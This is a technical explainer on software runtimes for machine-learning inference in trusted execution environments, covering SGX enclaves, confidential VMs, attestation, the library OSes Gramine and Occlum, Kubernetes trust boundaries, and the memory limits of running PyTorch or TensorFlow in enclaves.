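# Software runtimes and container stacks for machine learning in trusted execution environments

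## What must be added to trusted hardware before a model can run on it?

Confidential computing is a way of running software so that the computer's owner cannot look inside it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry body, defines it as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an area guarded by the processor, so that neither the machine's operating system nor its hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can read the area's memory or alter it undetected. "Attested" means that someone elsewhere can check what software the area holds before sending it anything secret.

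Older encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but not data "in use". A program normally has to decrypt data to compute on it, and whoever administers the machine can then copy it out of memory. For a language model, this exposes nearly everything. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that ordinary inference leaves the prompt, the generated tokens, the model weights and the KV cache (intermediate state stored to avoid reprocessing earlier text) in plaintext. The prompt may belong to a hospital and the weights to an AI company, and quite possibly neither owns the server.

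Chipmakers protect data in main memory by encrypting it with keys that no software on the machine can reach. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the current workload. The workload computes on the plaintext inside the chip, and the processor encrypts the result again before writing it back to memory.

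Trusted hardware alone protects a processor and some memory. A model also needs files, an operating system, drivers, usually a GPU, and in most data centers an orchestrator that decides where it runs. The software that provides or manages these either runs inside the protected area or stays outside and is treated as a possible source of attack.

### Enclaves and confidential VMs

The protected area is either an enclave or a confidential VM. An enclave, which Intel popularized with its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), surrounds a single process (a running program) or part of one. A confidential VM surrounds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The host is everything outside the TEE, namely the machine's operating system, its hypervisor and the people who administer them. The guest is the software inside a confidential VM.

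*Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) describes how AMD and Intel build confidential VMs differently. AMD puts a small separate processor on the chip to manage the encryption keys and a table recording which guest owns each page of physical memory. The memory controller checks that table on each access. Intel runs a piece of trusted software, the TDX module, in a special processor mode, where it sits between the hypervisor and the guests.

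The amount of code a user must trust depends heavily on the size of the protected area. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Misono and colleagues counted the lines of code in the TCB of a confidential VM in a default configuration. The guest's Linux kernel, the core of its operating system, had about 2.3 million lines. The guest firmware, which starts the VM, added 206,000 lines on AMD and 764,000 on Intel. AMD's security firmware had 29,000 lines and Intel's TDX module had 45,000. Most of the trusted code is therefore ordinary operating-system code that wasn't written with a hostile hypervisor in mind.

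An enclave can be far smaller than a confidential VM, but it takes more effort to use. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors in both SGX enclaves and TDX confidential VMs. They found TDX considerably easier to work with, especially for complex workloads, while SGX left less software to trust. On a single processor socket, overhead relative to an unprotected machine was 4.8 to 6.2 percent for the SGX setup and 5.5 to 10.7 percent for TDX, part of which comes from running in any virtual machine. Confidential VMs seem to be prevailing because they are more convenient. ANSSI expects most future development to happen on them, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favor of TDX after the Diamond Rapids generation.

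### Who the adversary is, and what the promise leaves out

ANSSI sorts attackers into four groups: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the chip's manufacturer or a party in its supply chain. Ordinary virtual machines already separate customers from one another. A TEE adds a defense against the administrator. In Misono and colleagues' threat model, the administrator may control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor, the peripheral devices and every input that reaches the guest. On a cluster, the orchestrator's operator is also a potential attacker.

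Keeping host software out of the TCB is useful even if the cloud provider is honest, because host software is large and has bugs. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, refers to a "potentially misbehaving host" and notes that the host need not be intentionally malicious.

Trusted hardware does not guarantee availability, because the host controls the processor time and can decline to run the guest. Nor does it guarantee the quality of the protected program. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for companies that serve proprietary weights on somebody else's cluster, excludes vulnerable inference code and applications that write their users' prompts into logs. It also excludes side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory access patterns and similar traces of a computation.

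Most physical attacks are out of scope as well, and they have become cheap. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit board that sits between the memory module and the server and blocks chosen writes. Memory encryption on current Intel and AMD servers keeps data secret but does not verify that it is up to date, so the processor decrypts the old contents without detecting the missing write. On TDX, *DDRop* used this to forge attestation reports. The usual reply is that cloud data centers have guards and locked doors. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design from the vendor Confidential.ai, is explicit about the assumption behind that reply. Its threat model trusts the company that houses the hardware not to tamper with it but distrusts the company that runs the hypervisor, and in a public cloud these are usually the same company.

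Attacks that the promise does cover have also succeeded. *Mior* (2026) describes one that needs no physical access. A malicious hypervisor changes the routing inside an AMD chip so that the security processor sets up its memory protections on a device the attacker controls instead of in real memory. The setup checks still pass, but the protections stay uninitialized, so the hypervisor can read and modify guest memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged host software can exploit a shortcut in AMD's cache lookup to recover data a guest has left in the processor.

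Before either attack came out, ANSSI had concluded that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It still calls protection from an untrusted hypervisor the core value of the technology, and notes that no other hardware mechanism on the market offers it. It advises switching confidential VMs on wherever they are available, as an extra layer, and keeping sensitive work away from any provider one considers hostile. It adds that Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, had no profile covering this kind of remote execution. ANSSI's assessment fits the record better than the vendors' does. Memory encryption stops an administrator who dumps a server's memory with standard tools, but an attack is still possible, though harder, for one with a research team.

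### Launch, measurement and attestation

When a user rents a confidential VM, the untrusted host creates it. The steps for working around this problem follow a fixed order.

1. The host copies the user's software image into memory and hands it over to the TEE hardware.
2. The hardware, or its trusted firmware, computes a hash of what it received. This hash is the measurement. Changing a single byte of the image would change it.
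3. The guest starts, and from here on the host has no direct access to its private memory.
4. The user sends a random number and asks for a report. The TEE returns one that contains the measurement, details of the processor and its firmware, and the random number, which shows that the report is new. A hardware-protected key signs it.
5. The user follows a chain of certificates from that key up to AMD or Intel, then compares the measurement with the expected value.

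Steps 4 and 5 are attestation. No secret should enter the TEE until both are complete. The image is sent unencrypted, so it cannot contain the key that decrypts the weights. ANSSI stresses that whoever holds that key must release it only to a workload that has passed attestation.

A launch measurement covers only what the host loaded at launch. Confidential VMs can add memory afterwards, as can enclaves since the second version of SGX, and the measurement does not cover what is loaded there. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of software checks the next before starting it. The measured firmware verifies the kernel, the kernel verifies the file system, and so on up to the application. Intel's TDX also has registers in which the guest can record later components, and the attestation report includes them. However, ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud provider's confidential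 VM let a customer check every link, because the provider supplied the first firmware and often would not open it for review. Even a complete chain establishes only which program started, and the launch measurement stays the same if an attacker later takes over that program.

Attestation also does not establish which machine is answering. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that secures web traffic. An attacker can divert the connection so that the client verifies a genuine server and then encrypts its data to a compromised one, because the evidence covers the software's integrity but not the server's location. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.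 A standards group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is now bringing formal verification into its work on the protocol.

### What one inference server needs from outside

vLLM's *Using Kubernetes*, a deployment guide for an open-source inference server, gives a concrete list of needs. Its example serves a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on one NVIDIA GPU. The server runs in a container, a package that holds a program together with its libraries and files, and Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, places that container on a machine. The configuration asks for the container image, about 50 gigabytes of storage for weights, an access token for the model repository Hugging Face, 2 gigabytes of shared memory, a GPU and a network port. None of these exists inside a bare TEE.

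The weights arrive as files on storage that the host manages. The host can read them if they are unencrypted, and it can corrupt them if the guest encrypts them without an integrity check. Even with encryption and integrity checks, the host can return an old version of the disk. Misono and colleagues suggest using trusted remote services to detect this.

The server constantly makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system, to open those files, reserve memory and start threads. In an enclave, these calls would normally go to the host's kernel. A library OS such as Gramine or Occlum, which reimplements operating-system functions inside the enclave, can handle some calls itself and checks the host's responses to the rest. A confidential VM has its own kernel, but that kernel still depends on the host for disk blocks, network packets and interrupts. Reshetova and Bilbao count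 all of these as attack surface, and warn that a host may also send well-formed but harmful values, such as a false time.

Threads also create a risk, because the host decides when each one runs. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) cites an attack that lowered a model's accuracy solely by manipulating the scheduling of threads in an ML pipeline.

In a typical cluster, a load balancer at the edge decrypts incoming traffic and forwards it, which would let the operator read every prompt. The encrypted connection therefore has to end inside the TEE.

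A GPU is harder to add because it needs a large driver and an ordinary one cannot reach a guest's private memory, so data must pass through a shared buffer that the host can see. ANSSI names the lack of support for such hardware as one reason the industry moved on from process enclaves. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, in which the guest checks the GPU's identity and the two exchange encrypted data through the shared buffer.

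Configuration is easy to overlook. The vLLM example names its container image by the tag "latest", which can refer to different contents from week to week. Its start command includes an option that lets the server run code from the model repository, and a launch measurement would not cover that code. The access token is stored in a Kubernetes Secret, which the cluster's administrators can normally read.

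The last component to add is the scheduler, Kubernetes, which chooses the machine, polls the server's health endpoint every few seconds, and kills the container if the checks fail for too long.

The host controls all of these interfaces until added software takes some of that control away. Misono and colleagues collected 58 vulnerabilities in AMD's and Intel's confidential VM technologies published up to June 2024. Of these, 47 let the host attack the guest, and 22 resulted from improper input validation.

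### How much of the program to protect

Developers have three broad ways of fitting such a server into a TEE. Lift-and-shift runs the whole unmodified application inside, with whatever operating-system layer it needs. Code partitioning runs only the program's sensitive functions inside, which keeps the TCB small but requires redesigning the program. Network splitting divides a neural network's computation between the TEE and an untrusted accelerator. *SpliTEE* (2026), for example, splits a large language model's computation between a TEE and ordinary GPUs on the same server. It assumes that the GPUs compute correctly but that the service provider sees everything sent to them.

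### From the pod to the cluster

Kubernetes adds its own boundaries. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as the smallest unit that users can deploy, made up of one or more containers that share storage and network and always run together. Each machine in the cluster is a node. The control plane is the set of services that store the cluster's desired state and decide what runs where. These services include an API server that takes requests, a database called etcd and a scheduler. On each node, a program called the kubelet makes sure that the assigned containers run.

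The Confidential Computing Consortium observes that an adversarial control plane has remote code execution, because its job is to start programs on other machines. Running a node inside a confidential VM therefore helps little if the node's kubelet will start anything an outsider requests. C8s addresses this with a checker on the node that rejects any container image not on a signed list.

The open-source project Confidential Containers instead runs each pod in its own confidential VM. Its developers argue that protecting a whole node brings too much code into the TCB, including the kubelet, while putting each container in its own TEE exposes traffic between cooperating containers. Asad and colleagues object that every deployment must then adapt to a special container runtime, which they consider not worthwhile for a large cluster with a single tenant. They also describe Constellation, from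 Edgeless Systems, which runs the control plane and all the nodes in confidential VMs. This removes the threat of a hostile control plane, but managed services such as Amazon's or Google's cannot offer the same protection because the provider runs the control plane.

| Boundary around | Inside | Left outside | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a network | Selected computations of the model | The GPU that does the rest | SpliTEE |
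| A process | One program, often with a library OS | The host's kernel and all other programs | Gramine on SGX |
| A pod | The pod's containers, a guest kernel and helper programs | The kubelet, the control plane and other pods | Confidential Containers |
| A node | All pods on the machine, its operating system and the kubelet | The control plane and the hypervisor | C8s, node-level setting |
| A cluster | All nodes and the control plane | The hypervisor and the cloud provider's staff | Constellation |

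## How does a library operating system run an unmodified program in an enclave?

To make a system call, an ordinary Linux program executes a processor instruction that switches to the kernel. The kernel then reads the details of the request from the program's memory and carries it out.

An ordinary system call fails inside an SGX enclave for two reasons. The processor rejects the system-call instruction, because code may leave an enclave only through designated exits. The kernel also couldn't read the request, because the arguments (such as a file name) and the space for the result are in memory that the host can't access. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an enclave runs as user-level code, so it can't operate a disk or a network card by itself.

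An enclave requests a system call through an "ocall", short for outside call. It copies the request into unprotected memory and exits, ordinary code outside makes the system call, and the enclave resumes with the result. With Intel's development kit, programmers have to split their application into a trusted and an untrusted part and define these calls themselves. Few teams would do that for a Python interpreter and every library a model needs, but with a library OS the work is done once and many programs can use it.

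Gramine is the most widely studied example. *Rapid Deployment of Confidential Cloud Applications with Gramine* (by its developers Kowalczyk, Kuvaiskii and colleagues) describes it as a reimplementation of the Linux system-call table in a library. The library sits in the enclave beside the program, so a system call becomes a function call that stays in protected memory.

Gramine handles many system calls entirely inside the enclave. For example, it keeps its own process numbers, which start at 1 and are unrelated to the host's. Moving to a different position in a file only changes a number in Gramine's memory. Reading from a disk or sending a packet needs the host, so Gramine forwards the request and checks the reply.

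Gramine cannot check some of the host's replies. SGX provides no way to control or verify when the host runs each thread, so Gramine leaves scheduling to the host. If a program requests thread priorities, Gramine returns a sensible default without querying the host.

### One file read, step by step

Suppose that a program in a Gramine enclave reads part of a model's configuration file.

1. The program calls the read function in libc, the standard C library, as it would on any Linux machine.
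2. Gramine supplies its own slightly modified libc, which calls the library OS at the point where a normal libc would execute the system-call instruction. If a program contains the raw instruction, the processor raises an exception, and Gramine catches it and treats it as a system call.
3. The library OS looks up the open file in its own tables and finds the current position. If the file exists only in the enclave's memory, the library OS copies the data to the program and the read ends here.
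4. Otherwise the request goes to the shielding layer, the code that guards the enclave's boundary. It places the file's identifier, the position and the number of bytes in unprotected memory and exits the enclave.
5. A small untrusted part of Gramine makes a normal system call, which may differ from the program's original one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a library OS that turns a plain read into one that states its position explicitly. The host's kernel fetches the bytes and leaves them in unprotected memory.
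6. Back inside the enclave, the shielding layer checks that the reply is possible. It rejects, for instance, a claim to have read more bytes than the program requested. It also copies the data into the enclave before anything uses it, so that the host can't change the data after the check.
7. Gramine verifies the contents against a stored hash or decrypts them, depending on the type of file. The library OS then moves the position forward and returns the number of bytes to the program.

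In step 6, Gramine checks the host's replies against its internal record of what should be true. Its developers present this as a defense against Iago attacks, in which a hostile host returns malicious answers to a protected program's requests. Each kind of forwarded request needs its own check, and the defense depends on the quality of those checks.

Leaving and re-entering an enclave is slow, and a program that makes many small requests to the host has to do it often. Some runtimes reduce this overhead with "exitless" calls, in which the enclave thread writes its request to shared memory and a helper thread outside picks it up, so the enclave thread doesn't have to leave the enclave.

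### Gramine's boundary with the host

Gramine existed before any library OS of its kind supported SGX. Work began in 2011, and the first release, under the name Graphene, accompanied a research paper in 2014. Its original purpose was to move Linux programs between platforms, and this shaped its design.

Everything that depends on the platform sits in one component, the platform adaptation layer (PAL). The library OS reaches the outside world only through the PAL's interface, which has fewer than 50 calls covering memory, threads, files and devices, compared with roughly 360 system calls in Linux. Gramine's *PAL host ABI* requires the interface to be stateless, narrow enough to give an attacker little to exploit, and independent of any particular host's native interface. Most of the interface comes from Drawbridge, an earlier library OS that Microsoft built from Windows.

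The narrow interface helps security because developers have to check only a few dozen kinds of reply. On SGX, the calls that cross the enclave boundary differ slightly from the PAL's. Kowalczyk and colleagues call these differences minor and expect to remove them.

A Gramine enclave contains the program, its libraries, a libc, the library OS and the shielding layer. All of this code is in the trusted computing base, and an exploitable bug in any of it could expose the program's secrets. The host's kernel is outside the trusted computing base.

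### The manifest

To run an unmodified program, Gramine needs a manifest, a configuration file that names the program to start, the files it may use and settings such as the stack size. The developer signs the manifest. Gramine builds a separate view of the file system from the manifest's entries instead of copying the host's directory tree into the enclave. Similarly, a Docker container can access only the volumes that its user attaches.

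Files from the host fall into three types, and the choice between them matters a great deal for security.

- Trusted files have a hash in the manifest, and the program can only read them. Program code and Python libraries normally belong here.
- Encrypted files are for private data. Gramine encrypts and decrypts them automatically and detects tampering. It refuses to open one that somebody has moved or renamed on the host, which stops the host from substituting one valid encrypted file for another.
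- Allowed files have no protection at all. The host can read them and change them at will.

According to Gramine's developers, the hashes of trusted files effectively become part of the enclave's measurement. A library that the program opens after launch must match its hash, so a remote party who accepts the launch measurement also accepts that library. Proprietary weights would instead go into an encrypted file, and their owner would release the key after attestation. To request attestation, the program writes its own data, such as the verifier's random number, to one special file and reads a signed report from another, which any programming language can do.

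The manifest also controls environment variables, the text settings that a program inherits from whatever starts it. Gramine's *Manifest syntax* explains that Gramine blocks the host's variables by default because most programs trust them completely. For example, an attacker who controls the variable LD_PRELOAD can make a program load a library of the attacker's choosing. A developer can turn off the block with a setting that has "insecure" in its name.

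Writing a manifest is tedious, and Kowalczyk and colleagues call it perhaps one of the hardest parts of adopting Gramine. A large Python application opens files from many directories, and the program may fail if the manifest omits one. Marking a whole directory as allowed fixes the error but also removes the protection for the files in it. Anyone who relies on someone else's Gramine enclave should therefore read the manifest as well as check the measurement.

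Gramine Shielded Containers (GSC) automates much of this. It generates a manifest from a Docker container image, which already lists most of what a program needs, then builds a new image that adds the manifest, Gramine and the supporting software for SGX. It can also sign the new image. The conversion must run on a machine the owner trusts, because that machine computes the hashes. For developers without a Docker image, a companion tool, Scaffolding for Gramine, builds one from a Python, Node.js, Java or .NET project.

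### One enclave for each process

Many Linux programs consist of several processes. Programs traditionally start a new process with fork, a system call that copies the running one. Gramine gives each process its own enclave and supports fork, a feature that Kowalczyk and colleagues describe as rare among library OSes.

As a result, a fork in Gramine has to create a new enclave and rebuild the parent's state inside it. The parent and child first verify each other through local attestation, which works between two enclaves on the same machine. They then communicate over a channel encrypted with a key that Gramine generates at random for each run. Pipes, signals and file locks all use encrypted messages that pass through the host. The first process coordinates the others by assigning process numbers and handling locks.

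This design improves security because the hardware keeps the processes apart and the host's kernel handles only encrypted messages, but it is slow and makes some features very hard to provide. SGX does not let two enclaves share protected memory, so shared memory would have to be outside the enclaves, where the host could change it. According to the June 2023 edition of Gramine's feature list, Gramine did not support shared memory, semaphores or message queues between processes. Two processes appending to the same file would overwrite each other's data. A known bug could also corrupt Gramine's internal state if one thread forked while another was changing that state.

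Each child process also takes up enclave memory, so the manifest has an option to forbid them. Many programs, including Python, can still run with this option set because they have a fallback for when they can't start a child process.

### Occlum puts all processes in one enclave

Occlum, from Tsinghua University, Ant Financial and others, instead runs all of a program's processes inside a single enclave. To start a process, it loads a program into a free part of that enclave. It copies data between processes within protected memory, so it doesn't need to encrypt the data. Occlum is written in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors.

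*Occlum* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2020) reports speedups over the best existing SGX library OS of up to 6,600 times on tests of individual operations and up to 500 times on applications that use many processes. Occlum's project page gives lower figures of up to 1,000 times for starting a process and 3 times for communication between processes. Liu and colleagues found that Occlum's throughput on pipes was about ten times Gramine's. The largest speedups probably reflect process creation, because Gramine has to build a whole enclave for each new process. An inference server that starts its workers once and keeps them running would gain little from faster process creation, but faster communication could help if the workers exchange a lot of data.

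Sharing an enclave weakens isolation between processes, because SGX protects an enclave from the outside but doesn't separate the processes within it. *Occlum* used software fault isolation to separate them. A compiler adds checks to a program so that it can't read, write or jump outside its own region of memory, and a separate verifier confirms that the checks are present before the program runs. To make the checks fast, Occlum used Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), a processor feature for testing whether an address lies within set bounds.

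Intel later deprecated MPX, and Occlum's developers removed it from Occlum. Kowalczyk and colleagues still describe Occlum as using MPX or software fault isolation, but Liu and colleagues attribute the fault isolation to the initial version only. Occlum now has an optional feature, off by default, that separates the library OS from the programs above it. The feature uses protection keys, which let a processor switch access to groups of memory pages on and off. Processes in a current Occlum enclave should probably be treated as trusting one another. That is acceptable for one company's inference server but poorly suited to customers who share an enclave.

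The other drawback is that Occlum doesn't support fork. A forked child receives a copy of its parent's memory at the same addresses, so that every address stored in the copy remains valid. When both processes share one enclave, the parent already occupies those addresses. Programs that rely on fork need source code changes to use another call, such as posix_spawn, which starts a new program without copying the old one.

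Researchers disagree about whether Occlum requires recompilation even for programs without fork. Kowalczyk and colleagues write that it does, while Liu and colleagues class it among systems that run unmodified programs. The project's own manual, Occlum (2023), supports Liu and colleagues. An existing program runs without recompilation if it meets three conditions:

- It doesn't call fork.
- It works with Occlum's customized libc, which a build tool substitutes for the original.
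- Its compiler made it position-independent, meaning that it can run at any memory address. Ubuntu 20.04's compiler does this by default.

The accounts may disagree because they describe Occlum at different times. The research prototype in Occlum (2019) included a modified compiler to add the isolation checks, and a program for that version would have had to be compiled with it.

Occlum's counterpart to the manifest, a file named Occlum.json, sets memory limits, lists which of the host's environment variables may enter the enclave, and restricts which programs the host can start inside it. Occlum's file systems include an encrypted one for private data and an unprotected one for exchanging files with the host. Occlum builds enclaves in debug mode unless the developer changes a setting, and a host can inspect the memory of a debug enclave. The attestation report shows which mode an enclave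 is in, so Occlum's developers advise clients to check the report.

### Other places to draw the line

Gramine and Occlum both handle the program's Linux system calls, while other projects work at a higher or lower level. The descriptions in the table come from Kowalczyk and colleagues. The activity ratings come from Liu and colleagues' survey of open-source projects, which ran to February 2026.

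| System | Level at which it takes over | Support for fork | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haven | The Windows system interface, through Drawbridge | Not applicable | Closed source |
| SCONE | The C library | Advertised | Closed source |
| Gramine | Linux system calls | Yes, in a new enclave | Weekly |
| Occlum | Linux system calls | No | Monthly |
| Mystikos | Linux system calls | Experimental | Monthly |
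| SGX-LKL | Disks and network devices | No | Inactive |

Haven, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2014, was the first system to show that a library OS could run existing programs in a TEE. It wasn't open source, which was part of the reason for porting Gramine to SGX.

SCONE replaces the C library with one designed for SGX. Developers have to compile their programs against it, which rules out software that comes only in binary form.

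SGX-LKL puts a port of the Linux kernel inside the enclave. Programs get Linux's real behavior, including its bugs, and the host handles only raw disk blocks and network packets. SGX-LKL can also hide the pattern of these disk and network operations, which might otherwise reveal something about the data. However, the user has to trust a large amount of kernel code. The boundary between trusted and untrusted software is in nearly the same place as in a confidential VM.

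Mystikos packs a program, its libraries, a file system and a library OS into one encrypted image. Liu and colleagues found that Mystikos passes system calls more directly to the Linux kernel and protects them in other ways, while Occlum processes most calls internally first.

A higher boundary generally means less trusted code inside the enclave but more complicated requests to the host, each of which needs careful checking. None of these projects avoids this trade-off, although Gramine's narrow PAL beneath a wide system-call layer is a reasonable compromise.

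### How much of Linux these systems provide

Published counts of supported system calls vary. Gramine's developers reported about 170 out of roughly 360 in June 2023, and Liu and colleagues counted 169 in the same version, 1.5. For Occlum, Kowalczyk and colleagues reported 200 out of 325 around 2024, while Liu and colleagues counted 158 standard calls in version 0.30, plus 5 that Occlum's developers added. The counts differ most for Mystikos, where Kowalczyk and colleagues reported 95 and Liu and colleagues counted 179 plus 24 additions. Different versions and different rules for what counts as supported probably explain most of the variation.

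The totals are a poor guide to whether a given program will run. Many of the calls that Gramine lacks make no sense for a single application, such as those that reboot the machine or load a kernel module. Gramine also accepts some calls without carrying them out. For example, it always reports success for a request to keep memory from being swapped to disk, but does nothing. It also doesn't update file modification times. Programs that only need the call to report success run normally, but a program that depends on the real effect can go wrong without any error message.

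Memory permissions are a more serious case. The first version of SGX fixed an enclave's memory at launch. On machines without the later extension for dynamic memory, Gramine makes all enclave memory readable, writable and executable, and silently ignores requests to restrict it. Linux programs use such restrictions to make bugs harder to exploit, and they lose that protection on these machines.

### Maintenance and available processors

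Gramine is better maintained than Occlum. The latest version on its download mirror is 1.9, released in June 2025 (Gramine, 2025). This version can recover encrypted files, lets a single process append to a file, and includes security fixes for the encryption library it uses. It also drops support for EPID, an older Intel attestation scheme, and for processors without the flexible launch control feature.

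Occlum's development has slowed but not stopped. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source repositories, recorded two commits and no activity on reported issues in the 90 days before August 11, 2025. The last code change it recorded was in late October 2025. A separate branch holds a preview of version 1.0. A team that chooses Occlum for a new deployment should expect to fix problems itself.

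Both depend on Intel continuing to sell processors with SGX. Intel has dropped the feature from its Core processors for personal computers, and its Xeon W workstation chips lack it, according to Intel's support pages. Intel's current list of processors with SGX includes the third to fifth generations of Xeon Scalable, Xeon 6, and the Xeon Max, D and E lines. The Xeon 6 models on the list support up to 512 gigabytes of enclave memory per processor, while a Xeon E supports at most half a gigabyte. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits in the enclave memory of a Xeon 6 but not a Xeon E.

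Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) lists both SGX and TDX for Xeon 6 and for Xeon 6+, which launched on June 1, 2026. Diamond Rapids, reportedly the last generation with SGX, follows in 2027. Gramine's developers have partly prepared for the end of SGX by building an experimental version for TDX, for which they left the library OS unchanged and wrote a new PAL of about 17,000 lines.

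## What does it take to run PyTorch or TensorFlow in an SGX enclave?

With a library OS, PyTorch can run in an SGX enclave without any change to the user's script. Most of the work is in configuring the environment around the script and finding enough protected memory. Gramine's *PyTorch PPML Framework Tutorial* (PPML means privacy-preserving machine learning) demonstrates the process with a short script that runs the AlexNet image classifier on a photograph of a dog and writes the five most likely labels to a file.

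The tutorial follows a design from *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple* (Lee, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2020), written when Gramine was still called Graphene. The paper assumes that hardware fixes have dealt with the known attacks on SGX, including side channels.

### From encrypted files to an encrypted answer

1. On a trusted machine, the owner generates a random 128-bit key and encrypts the photograph, the list of labels and the weights. Only the encrypted copies go to the cloud.
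2. The owner writes a manifest. Gramine's signing tool adds a hash of every trusted file, signs the result and reports the measurement that the finished enclave should have.
3. The owner starts a key server, also on a trusted machine.
4. The cloud machine launches the enclave. Before Python starts, a Gramine library inside the enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key server and presents a certificate that contains the attestation evidence.
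5. The key server checks that the processor is genuine and up to date and that the enclave is the expected one. Only then does it send the key.
6. Python starts and the script opens its files as usual. Gramine decrypts them in blocks of 4 kilobytes. It also keeps a tree of hashes over the blocks, which exposes any change the host has made.
7. The script writes its answer to an encrypted file. The owner downloads the file and decrypts it with the same key.

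### What the manifest has to contain

The manifest takes more care than any other step. The table lists the entries this example depends on.

| Entry | What it does here | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| libos.entrypoint | Names the program to start, which is the Python interpreter, since PyTorch is a set of libraries that Python loads | Gramine has no program to run |
| loader.argv | Fixes the command line, including the script's name | Python starts without a script |
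| fs.mounts | Makes chosen host directories visible, including Gramine's C library and the installed Python packages | Python can't find the package and the import fails |
| fs.mounts, type "encrypted" | Marks the photograph, labels, weights and result for automatic encryption and decryption | The script stops when it tries to load the weights |
| sgx.trusted_files | Lists the code and libraries whose hashes Gramine must check | Gramine refuses to open a file even though it is visible |
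| sgx.remote_attestation | Selects Intel's attestation scheme for data centers | The enclave can't prove what it is, so it gets no key |
| loader.env | Loads the key-fetching library, gives the key server's address and makes the received secret the file key | The encrypted files stay unreadable |

The manifest also sets the enclave's size and number of threads. The key-fetching library needs a few network configuration files and the certificate that identifies the key server, and all of these should be listed as trusted files.

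A missing package usually causes an obvious error, but a missing optional package may not, because many Python libraries catch the failed import and continue with a slower method. Upgrading a package after signing the manifest also causes a failure, because the new file doesn't match the hash in the manifest. The owner then has to sign the manifest again and give the key server the new measurement.

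Other mistakes leave the program working but unprotected. If the developer lists the weights as a trusted or allowed file instead of an encrypted one, the script runs normally, but the weights are on the host's disk in plaintext.

Some of the tutorial's settings are unsafe for production. Its manifest lets the host set command-line arguments and environment variables. Python can take code as a command-line argument, so a hostile host could run its own code in the enclave and read the weights after the key arrives. The tutorial uses this configuration for simplicity but warns against it. It also uses dummy certificates and runs the key server on the same machine as the enclave.

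Fixed values in the manifest solve the problem for ordinary settings, but the host can see them, so they can't include passwords. Gramine cannot yet read arguments or environment variables from an encrypted file, because it sets them up before it has the key. A secret such as a model repository's access token must therefore come from the key server or from an encrypted file that the program opens later.

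### How much protected memory a model needs

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights alone. The framework also takes up space, which *InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis) puts at about 760 megabytes for PyTorch and 1.3 gigabytes for TensorFlow. A language model also needs room for its KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users.

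SGX keeps enclave memory in a reserved region called the enclave page cache (EPC). On early processors the EPC had 128 megabytes, of which programs could use about 93, according to *S3ML* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2020). PyTorch alone is eight times the size of that usable memory, and the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model are about 170 times its size. A current Xeon 6 server has up to 512 gigabytes of enclave memory per processor, and the same weights would take up about 3 percent of that maximum.

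An enclave can be larger than the EPC because, when the EPC is full, the processor encrypts a 4-kilobyte page and the host moves it to ordinary memory. When the program next needs that page, the processor decrypts it and checks that nobody has changed it. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which this paging slowed programs fivefold on average.

Language models are a particularly bad case for paging. A standard model uses nearly all its weights to produce each token, so pages just evicted from the EPC are soon needed again. With 93 megabytes of EPC, an 8-billion-parameter model answering one user would load about 4 million pages per token.

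The second version of SGX introduced dynamic memory management, which lets an enclave add and remove pages after launch. A program therefore no longer has to reserve its maximum memory at the start, but the feature doesn't enlarge the EPC.

The second version of SGX, on newer processors, offers more memory, but Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis note that it has a relaxed threat model and only partly protects against physical attacks. They ran their system on the first version, whose fixed memory was enough, and left open whether better performance would justify the weaker security. The DDRop attack on TDX shows that physical attacks on current servers are practical.

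### Systems built for early SGX

Early systems mostly tried to fit a model into about 90 megabytes of enclave memory. *TensorSCONE* (Kunkel, Le Quoc et al., 2019) ran TensorFlow on SCONE, a runtime with its own C library.

Running TensorFlow in an SGX enclave with SCONE meant giving up the usual Python interface. Importing a Python package loads libraries at runtime, which SCONE blocked by default because the enclave's measurement wouldn't cover those libraries. Building the Python package also required fork, which SCONE's released version didn't yet support. Users could still define a network in Python and export it, but a C++ program had to run it. For one training program, this meant writing code by hand to manage the threads and queues that the Python interface normally handles.

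Kunkel and colleagues used the full TensorFlow for training and TensorFlow Lite, a smaller version for phones, for classification. Their test model, Inception-v4, took up 163 megabytes, and the whole process needed about 330 megabytes. It classified 0.85 images per second in the enclave, 32 percent of the normal rate of 2.69 outside. With SCONE in a simulated enclave, throughput was 86 percent of normal. Most of the loss therefore came from the SGX hardware, and they suspect paging was the cause. Encrypting the files added about 2 percent to the running time.

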